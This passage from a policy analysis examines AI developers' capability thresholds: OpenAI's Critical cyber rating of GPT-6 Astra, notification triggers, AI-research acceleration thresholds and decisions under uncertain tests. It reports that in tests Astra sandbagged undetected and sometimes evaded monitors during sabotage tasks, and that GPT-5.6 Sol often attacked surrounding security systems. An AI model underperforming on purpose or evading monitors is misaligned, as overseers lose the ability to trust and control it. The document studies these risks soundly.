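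Irregular, an outside company, also tested the model in cooperation with OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges built on real systems. The other figures in the table are OpenAI's own, as listed in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI measured its highest scores without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
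|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | 86 of 226 (38%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 2.5 |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% | 3.4 |
| SRE-Bench, understanding programs without their source code | 88.0% | 55.9% | 1.6 |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 1.4 |

All four tests show a clear improvement, but its size varies widely. A relative trigger set at a doubling of the score would have fired on the first two tests but not the others. None of these scores marks the boundary of Critical, because the framework defines that tier in words.

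The expert assessments come closer to that definition. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, which is strong evidence that the model can defeat good protection. But the definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's examples cover only a few pieces of software. Irregular's results suggest that the ability is broader, but solving a challenge is not always equivalent to breaking into a hardened critical system. Given the remaining doubt, OpenAI appears to have chosen the more cautious interpretation.

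Irregular's work is therefore a second source confirming a sharp gain. It is weaker support for the rating itself, because the rating depended on how OpenAI interpreted its own definition.

### Who knew before the public

The US government knew something about Astra by the time the public did. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The official did not say when. OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before the announcement, so any private warning about that conclusion came less than a day earlier.

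Officials may have heard about the model earlier. Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline* reports that chief executive Sam Altman planned to meet the Treasury and Commerce secretaries in late July as part of an effort to brief policymakers on the company's "latest advanced model". If that model was Astra, the officials could have learned that it was powerful, but not that OpenAI could not rule out Critical.

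The government later reviewed Astra before its release. Altman confirmed the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) and stressed that it was voluntary. The administration's process can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days, but the White House does not plan to publish the rules. The public therefore knows that a review took place, but not what it found or whether officials agreed with the rating.

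No public account identifies a foreign government that OpenAI warned about Astra before 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) describes the nearest precedent, briefings in April on a different model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and demonstrated the model in Washington to about 50 federal cyber defenders. The agencies could apply to use the product, so the briefings were closer to a sales demonstration than to a warning.

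The wording of a notification trigger would have greatly affected how much notice other states received. A duty to notify when a developer cannot rule out Critical would have given them 27 days before the release, compared with two days if the duty had begun only when OpenAI confirmed the rating.

Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI postponed the GPT-5.6 models for several weeks after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so at least one government wanted to act on a model that a trigger set at Critical would have missed.

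### Nothing between High and Critical

For six months, High was the only tier that OpenAI's strongest models had reached in cybersecurity. The rating didn't distinguish a model that had just crossed the High threshold from one that was close to Critical. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said in 2025 that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded "extremely high", but a model reached it within about 16 months.

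The framework does provide for some early action. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group can order deeper tests of a model that may be nearing Critical. Both provisions depend on someone noticing in time. Unlike Google's alert thresholds, neither sets a test result that obliges staff to act.

Early preparation had worked better in biology. In June 2025, OpenAI published the steps it was taking to strengthen safeguards and bring in outside experts. Its models were approaching High in that field but had not yet reached the level that required those protections. With Astra, OpenAI announced its first steps when the model might already have passed the threshold.

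In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical, but no new version had appeared by 7 August. OpenAI did have some controls ready, largely because it had spent the preceding weeks securing its systems after the Hugging Face breach. Without the breach, it would probably have had to start more of this work in August.

A middle level would have been useful even if it had required no pause. The 2023 definition of High could serve as a starting point, with OpenAI required to finish specifying the Critical safeguards once a model could find serious flaws in some hardened targets. The level might not have given OpenAI much extra time, since Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges as its predecessor, and a model can skip a narrow level entirely between two releases. But OpenAI could also have applied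 the level to unfinished versions during training, which would have improved its chance of detecting the change.

### Vague terms and self-assessment

The 2025 commentary mainly argues that the terms are too vague to constrain anyone. In biology, High begins when a model gives "meaningful" help to novices, which could mean that one novice in ten thousand succeeds or that all of them do. In cybersecurity, the definition depends on automation, but a model might make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work. The commentary also objects that OpenAI mentions no safety margin. OpenAI acknowledges that users may get more out of a model than its testers did and describes its test results as a lower bound on ability, but deciding that a model is still below a threshold requires an upper bound.

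The commentary is equally critical of the standard for safeguards, because "sufficiently minimize" could fit any level of danger and OpenAI does not explain how sure it has to be. Astra's release illustrates the problem. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. These are large improvements, and OpenAI has further layers of protection behind them. But it had published no pass mark in advance, so outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would also have been enough.

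However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to underperform, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses, fairly, that these were mostly tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. But monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI had added because of the Critical rating, and a published standard would show how much weakness in monitoring the company was prepared to accept.

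The condition for ending a halt has drawn similar criticism. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post from before the Astra announcement, calls it "completely circular", because development may resume once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a standard it has never published. The post recommends that companies publish their criteria before they rate a model. This would pose little risk for OpenAI, since a standard for safeguards can leave out the details that would help an attacker.

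OpenAI also judges its own compliance. Its leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without the group's advice, although the Board can reverse the outcome. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit the scorecard, but according to the commentary, it ignored that promise. In the 2025 version, OpenAI offers outside evaluation only where it thinks a release warrants it and an evaluator is available, which the commentary describes as weaker but more honest.

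OpenAI's self-assessment of Astra went against its commercial interest. The company reported "great cost and delays" from its new security work, which gave it a reason to rate the model lower. A reputation for building dangerously powerful models can also attract customers, but probably not enough to make up for a stalled training run. OpenAI's decision that its safeguards were good enough deserves more suspicion, because that decision served its commercial interest.

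OpenAI has defended its decision to release the model widely. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* quotes Altman as writing that it was not a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few". OpenAI also argues that defenders need such models to find flaws before attackers do. But Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its restrictions would block some legitimate defensive work.

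### If a rival releases first

The framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger to everyone, and that its own safeguards could then do less to reduce it. It must first confirm rigorously that the release has happened. It may then adjust its requirements only if it:

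- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The 2025 commentary partly approves of this clause. It doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than a rival, but considers a promise to announce the change and provide evidence better than silence. The clause might also make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards had become inadequate.

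The condition about rivals is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could satisfy it with very few safeguards if the rival has none. Several developers with the same clause could also weaken their safeguards in turn, each keeping them slightly stronger than the weakest developer's. The requirement not to increase the overall risk should limit this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement, and each small reduction may look harmless when a dangerous model is already available.

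OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that the safeguards were sufficient in themselves, without relying on the clause. The clause does not change the capability rating, so a rule requiring notification at Critical would still apply after a rival's release.

### The rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise its safety rules to bring together its new safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the main reason was that models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. Chief scientist Jakob Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI also felt an urgent need to prepare for similar advances at other developers.

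In its September guidelines on safety cases for training, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Such a rule would apply whatever tier the model had reached.

OpenAI's November description of its risk management follows the same approach, with separate safeguards for research, internal use, and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that models now train without an internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has gone online anyway, the system stops the job automatically. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output must then end within 35 seconds. That limit starts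 with the order, so it excludes the time people take to notice a problem and decide to stop the job.

Organising safeguards by stage reduces the harm from a late rating. If OpenAI trains every frontier model in isolation, one that turns out to be Critical will already have had strong protections. The drawback is that OpenAI must apply expensive controls to many models that would never have needed them.

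OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announces that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring on site. This partly answers the criticism that nobody outside OpenAI checks whether its protections work, but the organisations' remit does not include deciding when a model is High or Critical.

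High and Critical keep their 2025 definitions until OpenAI publishes the new version. The company has already moved both thresholds once. A treaty that relied on OpenAI's term "Critical" without defining it would let the company change what states had to report.

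## Setting a threshold on the pace of AI progress

OpenAI's tiers for cybersecurity and biology describe what a model can do, and the danger is the same whether the model took a month or ten years to reach that level. AI that speeds up AI research needs a different kind of threshold, because if models begin to improve much faster, they could pass the levels for weapons and cyberattacks before anyone has run the tests or built the safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds for this, which compare the pace of progress with an earlier or expected pace.

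### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, which suits the current strengths of AI models and is easier to evaluate. A model can reach the threshold in either of two ways:

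- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- The pace of AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The replacement condition is an absolute trigger, and a company can test it directly only by taking its researchers off the work. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own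 tests. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

The acceleration condition covers that possibility. It requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice a baseline rate. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations, whichever is faster. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff, more computing power or higher productivity in general, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

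The causal test requires only plausibility, which is sensible because nobody can rerun a year of research without AI. The three-generation rule stops a single unusually good model from setting the baseline.

### Why doubling the rate squares the multiple

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which training compute grows 3× and algorithmic efficiency also grows 3×, so that effective compute grows 9×. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one. Growth multiplies from one year to the next, so the result is 9 × 9, or 81×, and not 18×. In general, if effective compute normally grows G-fold in a year, and progress becomes k times as fast, the new annual growth is:

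G^k

A small change in the assumed baseline therefore makes a large difference. If the baseline is the 35× a year that Anthropic estimated in its earlier policy, doubling the rate would mean growth of about 1,200× a year.

AI would also have to more than double the pace of algorithmic progress. If compute still grew 3× a year, algorithms would have to supply the other 27×, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. If, for illustration, the pace of algorithmic progress rose with the square root of the amount of research work, AI would have to multiply that work ninefold to triple the pace.

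### Three wordings in five months

The February 2026 version of the policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic meant doubling the progress of AI capabilities, but later explained that readers could also have taken this to mean doubling the productivity of researchers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) made that clear. It also replaced the fixed historical period with a single comparison, the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. In July, version 3.4 added the fastest past rate as a second comparison. It also tightened the forecast in the causal test, which had required only that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration and now requires that this seem likely.

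The table applies the April and July baselines to three hypothetical cases. In each, the fastest past growth without AI's help is 9× a year.

| Actual growth per year | Expected growth without AI's help | Doubled under the April wording? | Doubled under the July wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81× | 9× | Yes | Yes |
| 9× | 3× | Yes | No |
| 81× | 27× | No | No |

In the second case, which led Anthropic to change the wording, progress without AI has slowed, perhaps because chips are scarce, and AI has made up the difference. Anthropic argues that the overall trend might then continue unchanged if the other factors keep holding it back. That is a fair reason not to call it runaway progress. But AI would already account for half of the progress, and a new supply of chips could bring the acceleration very quickly.

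In the third case, a large increase in chips has raised the expected rate to 27×. Effective compute grows 81× in a year without reaching the threshold, because AI's own contribution is too small. Other governments would probably want to know about such fast growth, whatever its cause.

Anthropic says the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate, and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible, but it has not set any.

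### OpenAI's and Google's levels

OpenAI has two tiers for self-improvement. A model is High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' position in 2024. This tier requires only stronger security. A model is Critical if it can carry out AI research entirely by itself, and OpenAI gives two indicators of that:

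- a leading indicator, which is a superhuman research-scientist agent;
- a lagging indicator, which is a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks.

Google set two critical levels for machine-learning research in version 3 of its framework. A model reaches one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost.

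| Threshold | What the model can do | Change in pace | Baseline for the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replace all research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five on cost | 2× | The faster of the expected rate and the best past rate, both without significant AI help |
| OpenAI, High | Match a capable engineer assisting each researcher | None given | None (the comparison is with researchers in 2024) |
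| OpenAI, Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist | 5×, for several months | 2024 |
| Google, version 3 | Automate any team working on AI, at comparable cost | Substantial | Historical rates |

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress and OpenAI's is a quintupling, and compounding makes the gap between them much larger than it looks. If effective compute grew 9× in the baseline year, doubling the pace would give 81× a year and quintupling it would give 9^5, or about 59,000×. Tripling it would give 729×, which is past Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's. OpenAI's lagging indicator also needs several months of evidence, and about three new generations could arrive in the first three of those months.

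The leading indicator is supposed to give an earlier warning. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the Critical tier, objects that OpenAI never explains how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from a model already superhuman at narrower tasks. It also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in the GPT-5.5 system card, while biology had two and cybersecurity had three. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) lists evaluations for High self-improvement, whereas for biology it lists separate sets for High and Critical.

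The halt that OpenAI requires at Critical may also do little to slow the company's overall research if it covers only one model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on Astra on 7 August because of the model's cyber abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.

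### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an unusually direct record of the company's pace. It gives the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out set of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines with a break between them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

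The factor of seven is less certain than the break itself. Techkoll reports that METR's estimate ranges from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. METR left an unreleased internal model out of the calculation, but this did not create the break, since that model continues the improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions three other doubts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI also admits that the held-out set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely.

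A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss also differs from a sevenfold change in the growth of effective compute, because converting one to the other depends on a fitted scaling curve. If anything, the curve makes the break more striking, because with steady growth in effective compute, loss should fall more and more slowly as it approaches its floor.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that METR should have started from a simpler explanation of why it happened, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems. A model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, brought together two years of research, according to OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and the company also had spare computing power to train larger models soon afterwards. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but it fits the dates and requires no unusual contribution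 from AI.

Mowshowitz offers some support for this account, noting that OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Much of the sevenfold increase may therefore reflect how slow the earlier period was.

### What the record means under each threshold

Anthropic's condition concerns AI capabilities as a whole, which loss measures only partly, and the two capability indexes METR consulted show no matching break. If OpenAI had Anthropic's threshold, the loss record would be a good reason to investigate, but it would not show that the pace of progress had doubled. It would also be unclear whether the causal test was met.

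The factor of seven can't be properly compared with the factor of five that OpenAI's threshold requires, even though the faster fall has lasted for several months. The loss barely moved from o1 to o3, OpenAI's own example of a generational improvement, so it can't show how quickly such generations now arrive. METR's range also doesn't settle whether the increase in speed exceeds five. Google's level would require evidence that the use of a model had caused the acceleration, which a loss curve cannot provide.

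OpenAI has said that AI is speeding up its work, but not that the speedup meets its Critical threshold. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI found that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research but expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in pretraining methods, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

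Anthropic went further in the prospectus of 10 November that Zinner quotes, telling investors that it had met its threshold. Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Even with access to the redacted evidence, METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

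Outsiders disagree about why Anthropic's models began to improve faster. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that, on Epoch AI's capability index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

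dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's capability scores. METR had argued against the idea that there was only a one-off jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. dprkay found that a jump fits quite well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep. On that reading the lasting acceleration is real but falls short of a doubling. The graph has few points, though, and several curves fit them, so it can neither confirm nor refute what Anthropic told its investors.

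### Separating AI's contribution from everything else

Companies can easily measure how much their staff use AI. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than humans worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing on them each day. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. But OpenAI points out that its available computing power had also grown significantly, so the increase in experiments can't be attributed entirely to agents.

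Output is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026) that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. Others at METR disagree. Much depends on whether the rest of a researcher's work is a bottleneck. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code were useful only in fixed proportion to their other work, then even instant coding could at most double their output. An eightfold rise in code suggests either that the proportions are flexible or that much of the extra code is worth less.

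*My picture of the present in AI* gives a lower estimate, from earlier in 2026, that AI tools let engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic work as if they were 1.6 times as fast. If we use the square-root assumption above and treat all research as engineering, this would raise growth in effective compute from 9× a year to about 12×. Doubling researchers' productivity would raise it to about 14×. Both are well below 81×, so a large gain in productivity can change the overall pace only modestly.

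Better training data also complicates the accounting. In small experiments, Patel and Han found that data improvements between 2019 and 2025 made pretraining 12.0 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in the models. If an AI system now writes or filters some of that data, a tally of code would probably miss the resulting gain, and drafters would have to decide whether to count it as automated research.

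Recording who produced each improvement would make the causal test firmer. METR's *Notes* describe an attempt to sort contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, into those made by humans and those made by agents. A company could keep a similar log of changes to its main training runs. It would still have to judge mixed cases, in which a person has the idea and an agent does the work, and these are probably the most common. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents had successfully completed for its researchers over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

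### A baseline that moves

A threshold on pace can fail if its baseline rises along with the pace. Suppose a rule triggers when progress is twice as fast as in the previous year, and progress becomes 1.5 times as fast every year, measured on a log scale. The annual multiple goes from 9× to 27× and then to 140×. The pace has more than doubled in two years, but the rule never triggers because no single year is twice as fast as the one before.

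OpenAI fixes its baseline in 2024, so later acceleration doesn't raise it. Anthropic's baseline counts only progress made without significant AI contributions, but someone must decide when those contributions became significant. If Anthropic treated the faster pace that followed reasoning models, which was twice the older one, as normal human progress, a doubling would mean four times the older pace. With an older pace of 9× a year, the trigger would rise from 81× to 6,561× a year.

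A baseline can also be too low. OpenAI's loss fell slowly from 2022 to 2025, so almost any speedup would look large. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by about 0.028 in nine months, or nearly 0.04 a year. Compared with that step, the pace since February 2026 is about four times as fast instead of seven. A single step is too short to count as extended progress under Anthropic's rule, but it shows why Anthropic chose the fastest past rate over the average. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

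The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of years. Epoch AI examined four measures, and all but one accelerated when reasoning models arrived. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A fixed baseline year also becomes less useful over time, because that year's tests become too easy for new models and staff who joined later have never worked without AI. The rate of progress expected without AI, which Anthropic also uses, becomes more speculative each year.

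### How long a change takes to detect

A doubled pace takes time to show itself. After one month, effective compute would have grown 1.2× at the baseline rate in Anthropic's example and 1.4× at the doubled rate, and the uncertainty in the measurement could easily hide the difference. Suppose that a measurement of growth may be too high or too low by a factor of e. The two rates become clearly distinct when the lowest possible reading at the doubled rate exceeds the highest possible reading at the baseline rate. With growth of 9× a year, this takes t years, where:

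9^t = e²

| Possible error in either direction (e) | Months until the rates are distinct | Growth by then at the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 4.4 | 5× |
| 2× | 7.6 | 16× |
| 3× | 12 | 81× |

Current estimates of effective compute are hardly better than the last row. Better measurement would help, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant here are becoming harder to measure.

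The phrase "observe or expect" lets Anthropic act before the data are conclusive, and the company relied on expected models when it told investors that it had met the threshold. But outsiders can't verify an expectation, and a company could put off forming one, much as it could put off deciding that a model is significantly more dangerous. Requiring every developer to forecast its pace in writing at fixed intervals would prevent this delay and let others compare the forecasts with what happened.

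## Deciding when tests cannot rule out a crossing

A developer often has to decide how to treat a model before the evidence is conclusive. It can act once tests show that the model has crossed a threshold, or act unless tests rule out a crossing. The two rules lead to different decisions only when a model scores too high for staff to call it safe but too low for them to call it dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have both faced several such cases since 2025.

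### Anthropic's burden of proof

Between October 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline. ASL-3 safeguards were meant to stop misuse and theft by criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers, and ASL-4 safeguards would also protect a model's weights against states.

To keep a model at ASL-2, staff had to show that it was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If they could not, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" by applying the ASL-3 safeguards and running a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. Anthropic warned that it might be unable to rule out a crossing for "a substantial period", even while its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

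This rule calls for tests that can show a model is below the threshold. For one set of research tasks, Anthropic chose a score so low that any model below it clearly fell short of the threshold. A model that scored higher needed closer scrutiny, but the score did not prove that it had the dangerous ability. Google makes a response plan when a model reaches one of its alert thresholds, whereas Anthropic applied the full safeguards when it could not rule out a crossing.

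### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic first used ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below this threshold but improved on some related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to give its next top model stronger protections even if it had not yet established that they were needed.

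Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3. It noted that assessments take longer as models approach a threshold, so a developer that waits for a conclusive result will face the longest delay when danger is most plausible.

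The precaution had fairly small drawbacks. Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. It also limited the flow of data out of its secure systems, so that a thief would struggle to copy the weights unnoticed. Anthropic expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions, and it could remove the protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

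OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. The *ChatGPT agent system card* treated the product as High in biology and chemistry while stating that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI gave the same explanation when it rated the reasoning version of GPT-5.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, to be very capable but below the High threshold. In February 2026, it treated the model's successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High because it could not rule out that the new model had reached the threshold (*GPT-5.3-Codex system card*). In August, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra at the Critical level.

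### The AI research threshold

Anthropic found it harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, which a model reaches if it can do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works entirely remotely. Its tests for this had nearly stopped being useful by the time it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The table compares its assessments of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026.

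| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on research tasks (below 0.6 rules out a crossing) | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Staff surveyed | 18, mostly heavy users | 16, from a wider range of roles |
| Staff who thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher | None | 5 at first, none after follow-up |
| Median estimate of the gain in staff productivity | 100% | 100% |
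| Survey result needed to rule out a crossing | Fewer than half say it can replace a junior researcher, and median productivity less than triples | None set in advance |

Both models scored above the cutoff on the research tasks, so Anthropic relied heavily on the surveys to conclude that neither had crossed the threshold. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as in a "gray zone" and thought it highly probable that near-future models could cross it.

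The threshold required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Opus 4.6 already had the security, and Anthropic made the written case in the sabotage risk report it had promised. Its compliance therefore no longer depended on an uncertain judgement about the model's capability.

Anthropic (2025) had tried out the sabotage report format on Opus 4, with METR as an outside reviewer. In the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) reviewed this report too, with access to some nonpublic evidence. A sabotage report still requires judgement, but about whether the model and its safeguards are safe enough rather than whether the model can replace a researcher. It covers only harm from the model's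 own actions, so it cannot replace a threshold for weapons.

Anthropic had no such easy option for biological weapons. Its next threshold was the ability to give substantial help to a state's weapons programme, and it expected this to require ASL-4 safeguards, which its policy had yet to specify. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted "a substantial degree of uncertainty about the rule-out". On a strict reading of the rule, that much uncertainty should have counted as a failure to rule out a crossing. Anthropic's main evidence against a crossing was a trial in which experts who used the model still made critical errors that would have ruined their procedures. That evidence is relevant, but Anthropic seems to have applied the rule less strictly where compliance would have been more burdensome.

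In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that the process is breaking down. He doubts the process would reliably give the right answer for Opus 5, though he thinks every other developer's system is worse.

### Decisions later in 2026

Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic puts less weight than before on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2* of an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It restricted access to the model, but the summary's *Overview* attributes this to the model's hacking abilities, not to any requirement of the policy.

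Anthropic then became less sure about the threshold for novel weapons. In June, it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". By September it had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". It kept the previous generation's biological safeguards on the public version.

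On AI research, Anthropic was more confident in July that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Four months later it told investors that it had met its AI research threshold, so a reassuring assessment can go out of date within months.

### How the evidence fails

A low score is reassuring only if a dangerous model would have scored higher, and it might not have if the testers failed to elicit its full ability. On a task to speed up machine-learning code, Opus 4.6 achieved at best a 190× speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427×. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to reach 200× and about 40 hours to reach 300×, so changing the scaffold raised the model's result from slightly less than 8 hours of expert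 work to more than 40.

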